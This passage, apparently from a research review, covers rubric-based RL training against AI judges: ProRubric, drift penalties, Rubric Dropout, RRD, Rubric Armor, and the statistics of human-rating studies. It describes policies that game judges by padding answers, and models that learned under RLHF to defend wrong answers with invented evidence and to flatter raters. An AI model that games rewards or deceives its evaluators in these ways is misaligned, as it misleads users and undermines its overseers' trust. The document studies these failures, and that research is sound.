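The researchers describe the gap between ProRubric and the untrained model as a trade-off. They think the untrained model scores well on appropriateness because it gives conservative answers, which fail most of the coverage criteria, so a policy that covers more must give up some appropriateness.

A model of this size can avoid this trade-off. In the same study, a control model that imitated RubricHub's answers scored 66.3 on appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench (35.1 versus 34.7).

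The researchers also suggest that because ProRubric still adds up its groups' scores, the policy can still raise its reward by adding material. This explanation is more specific and fits the evidence better. The policy's answers averaged 9,800 characters, more than three times the untrained model's length. Appropriateness fell more slowly than with the weighted sum, but it still fell from 50.3 at step 50 to 35.3 at step 300.

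Combining ProRubric with a drift penalty closed much more of the gap. With the medium penalty, appropriateness reached 48.0 and coverage 30.5, and answers averaged 4,900 characters. This recovered 78% of the appropriateness lost with the weighted sum and kept 71% of the coverage gained. Using GPT-5.6-luna's grades, the recovery was 73%. The same penalty had hardly helped the weighted sum, so with a better reward, drift penalties can do more than stop the model from learning. With the strong penalty, ProRubric scored 53.6 on appropriateness, almost matching the untrained model, but only 28.4 on coverage.

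Adding the criterion that required the policy to answer the question and stay within scope also raised ProRubric's appropriateness, to 43.1, without reducing coverage. The researchers don't count this as part of their method, because the criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria check. The judge also applied it poorly. In a sample of answers that differed from the untrained model's only in added detail, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 67.3% of the judge's failing verdicts unwarranted. The criterion may therefore have worked mostly by penalizing length.

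Model judges disagree on whether ProRubric's medical answers are better than the untrained model's. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers in about two-thirds of the comparisons with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

### Leaving out some criteria at each step

Yang and colleagues proposed Rubric Dropout in August 2026 to address the decline that appears late in training against a weak judge. With a fixed rubric, the same shortcut can raise the reward at every step. For example, a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can keep getting credit for being "well-organized," whatever the answer contains.

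Rubric Dropout removes a random share of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, each time a prompt comes up in training. It always keeps at least three criteria and calculates the reward from those that remain. It uses the same remaining criteria for all 16 answers to a prompt, so their rewards stay comparable. The judge already grades all criteria in one request, so the method requires no extra judging.

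On the sore-throat rubric, answer A scored 0.59 and answer B scored 0.76. If dropout removes the criterion against telling readers they won't need a doctor, A scores 1.7/2.0 = 0.85 and B scores 1.3/2.0 = 0.65, so A ranks higher for that step. Removing any other criterion leaves B ahead. Dropout therefore makes the reward inconsistent when an answer's lead depends on one criterion, but preserves the lead of an answer that is better in many ways.

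Yang and colleagues express this idea by treating each criterion as dropping out independently with probability $f$. Before GRPO's standardization, an answer's expected lead over its group shrinks by the same factor, $1-f$, for every answer. The variance of that lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is the difference between the answer's verdict on it and the group's average. One large difference on a heavy criterion adds more variance than several small differences. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

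The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600. The gap is the score from GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, minus Claude's.

| Policy and field | Claude's score: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Gap: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
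| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 37.2 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 48.1 | 45.2 | 43.9 |

Dropout improved Claude's score by 2 to 7 points in science and narrowed the gap in every case. The medical gains were at most 3 points and could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout twice. The first run scored 26.2 and the second scored 23.1, which is no better than training without dropout. They ran nearly all the other settings only once.

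Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score Claude gave the largest policy peaked near step 200 with or without dropout. By step 600 it had fallen 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, while the dropout policy later averaged 57.4, so a developer who could find that peak would gain more by stopping there than by training longer with dropout. Finding the peak takes a second judge or a signal such as the self-internalization gap, and dropout is more useful to a developer who has neither.

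Dropping more criteria isn't always better. On the 8B medical policy, removing 60% of the criteria lowered Claude's score by half a point. Yang and colleagues suspect that the remaining criteria no longer covered all aspects of quality.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because one copy can stay in the rubric when the other is removed. With two copies and 50% dropout, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tested Block Dropout, which groups similarly worded criteria and removes them together. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain is for the 4B medical policy, compared with the weaker of its two ordinary dropout runs. Averaging both runs of each method reduces that gain to about 0.9.

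### Writing better rubrics before training

Rubric Dropout only removes criteria, so it can't help with a fault that no criterion covers. Other researchers have tried to write better criteria.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), a method developed at Meta. A model reads eight sample answers and proposes criteria. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model breaks it into narrower ones. The method then discards duplicates and criteria that favor a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. On one benchmark, rubrics grew from about 7 criteria to 20.

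The best version of RRD also gives less weight to criteria whose scores are correlated. It sets the weights in proportion to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. For example, suppose three criteria have equal variance, two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent. The correlated criteria get a weight of 0.73 each ($1/\sqrt{1.9}$) and the independent one gets 1. Together, the correlated pair counts for about 1.45 criteria instead of 2.

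Human preferences provided a test of the rubrics. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o predict which answer people had preferred in about 10,200 pairs.

| What GPT-4o used | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 67.1% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 55.2% |
| Rubric written after reading sample answers | 64.7% |
| RRD | 73.7% |

The judge performed much worse with a poorly built rubric than with no rubric, which supports the view that some losses come from the reward's design.

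For the trained policies, Shen and colleagues report benchmark scores instead of human preferences. On BiGGen Bench, a set of varied open-ended tasks graded by language models, Qwen3-4B scored 77.9 before training, 79.2 after training with ordinary rubrics and 82.8 after training with RRD. On HealthBench-Hard, completeness rose by 12.5 points and accuracy by 5.5. They also report that RRD raised the training reward by up to 160%, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubric methods. Those percentages don't fairly compare quality, because each policy's reward came from its own rubrics.

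RRD's filter could remove criteria that would prevent padding, because it is based on the assumption that the stronger model's answer is better. Shen and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail when people prefer caution or brevity, and they recommend turning the filter off or replacing it in such cases.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps in a rubric by having a model write an answer that should satisfy every criterion but contains a serious fault. If the answer gets full credit and another model confirms the fault, a repair model revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision only if the faulty answer now loses credit and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so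 the repair adds a check for the false location.

Across nine sets of answer pairs, judgments made with the repaired rubrics favored the designated better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote directly from the prompt. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

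Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small policies and had GPT-4.1 grade them on three benchmarks. Their rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that controlled for length or style. With that control, their rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's Arena-Hard score from 72.0 to 75.6, while ordinary rubrics raised it to 72.5, which suggests that the gain isn't only padding. But GPT-4.1 is also the judge that Liu and colleagues' deceptive policy misled. The method can also fix only faults that its attacking model produces and its quality judge recognizes, and a policy may find others during hundreds of training steps.

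People can also write the rubrics. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts did this for 1,000 training prompts at Surge AI, which supplies AI training data. Most of the prompts are requests for practical work such as business writing and scheduling. Before writing any criteria, the experts read several model answers and restated what the user wanted. For example, someone who summarizes an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help with the language doesn't need a beginner's vocabulary list.

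The experts then test each criterion by grading a reference answer themselves and checking that the judge gives the same verdict. Next, they edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes and check that the judge's verdict changes too. When one criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, the judge marked "his heart" as a violation, so the experts rewrote the criterion to define poetic alliteration. This procedure tests whether the judge detects the fault that a criterion describes, but it can't cover every answer that a policy will learn to write.

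After training with these rubrics, a 4-billion-parameter model met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on new prompts than before training. It also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge, two outside benchmarks of instruction following. These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from having experts write the rubrics. The scores measure whether the model met stated requirements, not whether people preferred its answers.

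### Which losses remain

The late decline seems to depend mostly on the judge and the length of training. A better judge or an earlier stop can avoid much of it, and Rubric Dropout can slow it. The early loss in medical advice is harder to remove. Better ways of combining criteria recovered a third to a half of it, and adding a drift penalty recovered more. The training algorithm stayed the same, so much of the loss comes from the reward, though these results don't show that any reward can remove all of it without giving up some of the gain in coverage.

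The evidence that these repairs produce better policies comes from benchmark scores and language-model judges. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lists human studies as a next step, and Yang and colleagues collected no data from people for Rubric Dropout. People supplied the preferences used to test RRD's judge and wrote the criteria that Mehta and colleagues used, but neither shows that readers prefer the resulting policies' answers.

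The closest human test of a better reward is the Alibaba study, in which people preferred stories from the policy whose reward model more closely matched screenwriters' taste. This suggests that improving the reward can improve what readers get, but storytelling was already the task on which judge-trained models did best with readers.

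## How much human ratings can show

Supporters and skeptics of training against an AI judge both cite human preferences. Studies with human raters are the best evidence that this training has improved stories and research plans, but a study can be too small to measure a gain, and its raters can share some of the judge's weaknesses.

### How many comparisons a study needs

Suppose people choose between an answer from the base model and one from the trained model. Researchers want to know whether the trained model's win rate differs from 50%, using the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of $p$, they need about

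$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

independent comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 782 |

Halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number.

A study with 40 comparisons and no ties needs 27 wins, or 67.5%, to reach statistical significance. If the true win rate were 60%, only about one in five such studies would reach significance, and each of those would overstate the win rate by at least 7.5 points. POLARIS-9B's win rate over its base model was also 67.5%, from 40 comparisons. The gain is probably real, but it could easily be smaller than this win rate suggests.

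Small studies are even weaker evidence that two models are equal. Rajendhran and colleagues say POLARIS-9B is on par with the larger Qwen model, but their interval of 41% to 61% is also consistent with a clear preference for either model.

In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), three evaluators with research experience compared 30 pairs of research reports from DeepRubric-8B and DR Tulu-8B, without knowing which model wrote which. By majority vote, they preferred the reports from DeepRubric-8B, which was trained with rubrics based on evidence from sources. If there are no ties, a model must win 21 of the 30 comparisons for the result to be statistically significant. The paper treats the result as a check on the direction of the gain, not an estimate of its size. DR Tulu-8B was also trained against rubrics, so the comparison doesn't show what this kind of training adds to a base model.

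### Several ratings of one prompt

The calculation assumes independent comparisons, but studies often have several people rate the same pair. If one story is plainly better, the second and third raters will mostly repeat the first rater's verdict. With $m$ ratings for each of $n$ pairs, the equivalent number of independent comparisons is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts on the same pair. If raters always agree, the extra ratings add nothing. If their verdicts are unrelated, every rating counts in full.

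For choices between two texts, $\rho$ is close to kappa, the standard measure of agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two raters agree, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. In the story study by Motwani and colleagues, any two annotators agreed about 81% of the time. Because annotators chose the trained model 70.5% of the time, they would agree 58% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore about 0.53, and the study's 1,500 ratings carry about as much information as 730 independent ones.

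The experts who compared research plans for Goel and colleagues agreed with one another an estimated 55% of the time, which is no better than chance, so their 300 ratings are almost as informative as 300 independent ones.

| Study | Ratings | Kappa for which text is better | Equivalent independent ratings | Approximate 95% range for the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajendhran and colleagues | 40 | – | About 40 | 55–80% |
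| Goel and colleagues | 300 | About 0 | About 300 | 65–75% |
| Motwani and colleagues | 1,500 | 0.53 | About 730 | 67–74% |

For POLARIS, resampling the prompts gave almost the same interval as treating all 40 ratings as independent, so repeated ratings on the same prompt also added little uncertainty to that study's result. The interval for the study by Motwani and colleagues would be wider if several of its 500 pairs came from one prompt.

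These ranges account for variation between prompts, but not between raters. If readers' personal win rates for the trained model varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of two readers would have a standard error of 7 points, however many stories they read. With 25 readers, it would be 2 points. The 25 experts in the research-plan study are therefore a much better sample of possible users than the two or three people who rated stories.

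### What moderate agreement means

When raters give scores, researchers often report an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts rather than from the raters. Rajendhran and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.538 for the average of two raters' scores, which converts to 0.37 for a single rater. They also report a single-rater weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, of 0.364, so both measures indicate the same modest agreement. At that level, researchers would need to average the scores of about seven raters per text to reach an intraclass correlation of 0.8.

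When raters often disagree, a win rate is ambiguous. If they disagree because they make mistakes, the trained model's true advantage is larger than the measured one. For example, suppose the trained model wrote the better story for 80% of prompts and each rater recognized the better story 80% of the time. The measured win rate would be 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But if raters disagree because their tastes differ, a 68% win rate means that readers preferred the untrained model's story about a third of the time. Neither kappa nor the intraclass correlation can distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. Asking the same people to rate the same pairs again some weeks later would help, because mistakes would change more than tastes.

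Some preferences seem to be weakly held. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people on the survey site Prolific to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the rejected answer for being specific and accurate. The page didn't show the two answers side by side, so the experiment partly tests memory, and the original choices may still have been sensible. But it suggests that a single quick preference, even with a written reason, is weak evidence of which answer is better.

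Ratings can be reliable on average even when individual ratings are not. The experts who compared research plans hardly agreed on which plans were better, but they preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, which is well above chance. This result shows that the plans improved on average, but it can't be used to tell which plans improved.

### Expert and general readers

A larger study can still give the wrong answer if its raters differ from the people who will read the text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short literary excerpts by trained writers with excerpts by AI models. Its readers, 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated members of the public, made 10,920 judgments without knowing who had written each excerpt. The researchers calculated uncertainty by reader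 because one person's judgments tend to resemble one another.

The win rates below are converted from the odds ratios the study reports. Some models received only instructions and examples, while another was fine-tuned on the complete works of the author it imitated.

| AI writing | AI's win rate for quality, trained readers | AI's win rate for quality, general readers |
|---|---|---|
| Models given instructions and examples | 27% | 57% |
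| Model fine-tuned on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

On the first kind of writing, the two groups came to opposite conclusions. The trained readers also agreed with one another more (kappa 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers). Despite their low agreement, the general readers chose the AI excerpts clearly more often than chance, so their average preference is still meaningful.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar split. Expert judges preferred human writing to writing from prompted models in 82.7% of comparisons, 38.7 points more often than lay judges did. After the models were fine-tuned on an author's work, the gap between expert and lay judges shrank to 6.7 points. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and overly ornate language that experts had used to tell AI writing from human writing.

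Neither study trained a model against a judge, but both make it harder to generalize from the raters in the story studies to other readers. Readers without the POLARIS raters' editing and writing experience might have minded the heavy language less and preferred the trained model more often. A test with literary editors might have found a smaller gain.

Experts can also be lenient raters, as Goel and colleagues' experts were when they graded against rubrics. The majority verdict of three model judges agreed with the experts' consensus with a kappa of only 0.297. Leniency does less harm when raters compare two plans, because it applies to both. But a pass rate based on lenient grading can miss the difference between a plan that treats a point poorly and one that treats it well, because both may pass.

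### Faults that raters share with judges

People can reward the same features that mislead model judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, measured how often people and models preferred the longer of two answers. The human preference was strongest in Hindi, where people chose the longer answer as more relevant 85.6% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge in several of the rubric studies, favored longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while two smaller models favored them slightly less than people did. A longer answer may contain more useful material, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. But replacing the model judge with people doesn't rule out the possibility that padding raised the ratings.

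People are a better check on some other faults. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of people, reward models and model judges for answers with particular features. The models favored jargon and vague claims much more than people did, but people and reward models were similarly likely to prefer answers that agreed with the user. Human raters should therefore notice if training makes answers vaguer, but may approve if it makes them more flattering. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people also judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. A policy that learns to sound certain could therefore please both a judge and a human rater without becoming more accurate.

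### When people approved wrong answers

The best-known experiment on this danger used the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. The models either answered a question about a long passage and argued for their choice, or wrote a computer program.

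The researchers recruited 35 people through Upwork to evaluate answers to questions and 10 students to evaluate programs. They used 250 questions from each task and didn't tell the evaluators whether an output came from before or after training. The evaluators had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to test a program. They earned more for correct judgments.

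| Task and reward | Change in approval rate | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built from general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the outputs after training, but the share that were correct barely rose. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase in approval. Reduced effort by the evaluators can't explain it either, because they used the full three minutes for both models' answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments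 and more convincing invented evidence.

A later critique casts doubt on how often ordinary training would cause this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original study's code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it.

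When they repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer policy but without the full passages, accuracy stayed near chance, though the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not recur. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check everything.

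The critique weakens the claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but not the finding that evaluators approved about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, even with the passage in front of them. The setup also resembles some uses of AI judges. An AI judge that grades a research report without opening its sources can't tell a real statistic from an invented one, and neither can a hurried human rater.

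*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with an evaluator's top rating to more than 80%. But on a benchmark called Marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric and made more unverified claims. Higher ratings therefore don't show that answers have become more honest.

### What stronger designs add

Hiding the models' names from raters removes one source of favoritism, and showing the two texts in random order prevents a preference for the first one from helping either model. But raters can still see each model's style. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained readers were less likely to choose excerpts that a software detector identified as AI writing. When raters compare a base model with its trained version, long lists or a new way of opening answers could also reveal which model wrote which text.

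Length matching tests whether people prefer the content or just more of it. Researchers can set a limit, as Goel and colleagues did with 750 words, but the trained model may still write longer responses within it. A closer test would compare only pairs of similar length, or show how the win rate changes with the difference in length. Matching can also remove a real benefit, for example when a story needs more room to reach its ending, so it makes sense to report results with and without it.

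Factual checking can catch errors that preference ratings miss. In the question task used by Wen and colleagues, three to five people working without time limits supplied the correct answers, and the evaluators' mistakes could be found only by comparison with those answers. Medical advice and research reports would need specialists with time to check claims against sources. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of repetitive habits in AI writing, recommends scoring readability separately from faithfulness and support. It also suggests testing comprehension or behavior in addition to asking what people prefer.

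Having people rate several checkpoints would show when a gain for readers stops growing. The human studies of finished models can't locate the peak that researchers have found with model judges, and finding it would require many more ratings. To detect a fall in the win rate over the base model from 70% to 60%, a study would need about 356 independent comparisons at each checkpoint. If people compared the two checkpoints directly, then under the model behind Elo ratings they would prefer the earlier one about 61% of the time, and detecting that preference would take only about 160 comparisons.

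### Evidence from larger models

No AI company appears to have published a blinded human comparison that isolates the effect of training one of its flagship models against an AI judge. The nearest results come from company researchers using smaller models. The research-plan study, led by Meta, used a model with 30 billion parameters, only 3 billion of them active at a time. Alibaba's story study used a model with 72 billion parameters, but its reward model was trained partly on screenwriters' choices. Most of the other public evidence comes from models with about 4 to 32 billion parameters.

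Comparisons between different models don't show what reinforcement learning contributed. In *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), three annotators preferred the paper's 32-billion-parameter model's writing to that of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, but these models also differ in their original training and in many later steps.

Results from small models may not carry over to stronger ones, which may already write much of what readers want and so have less room to improve. If judge training gave a flagship model a win rate of only 55% over its earlier version, a company would need about 780 independent comparisons to detect the gain. That is nearly 20 times as many as the POLARIS study had, but less than a tenth of the number of judgments Chakrabarty and colleagues collected.
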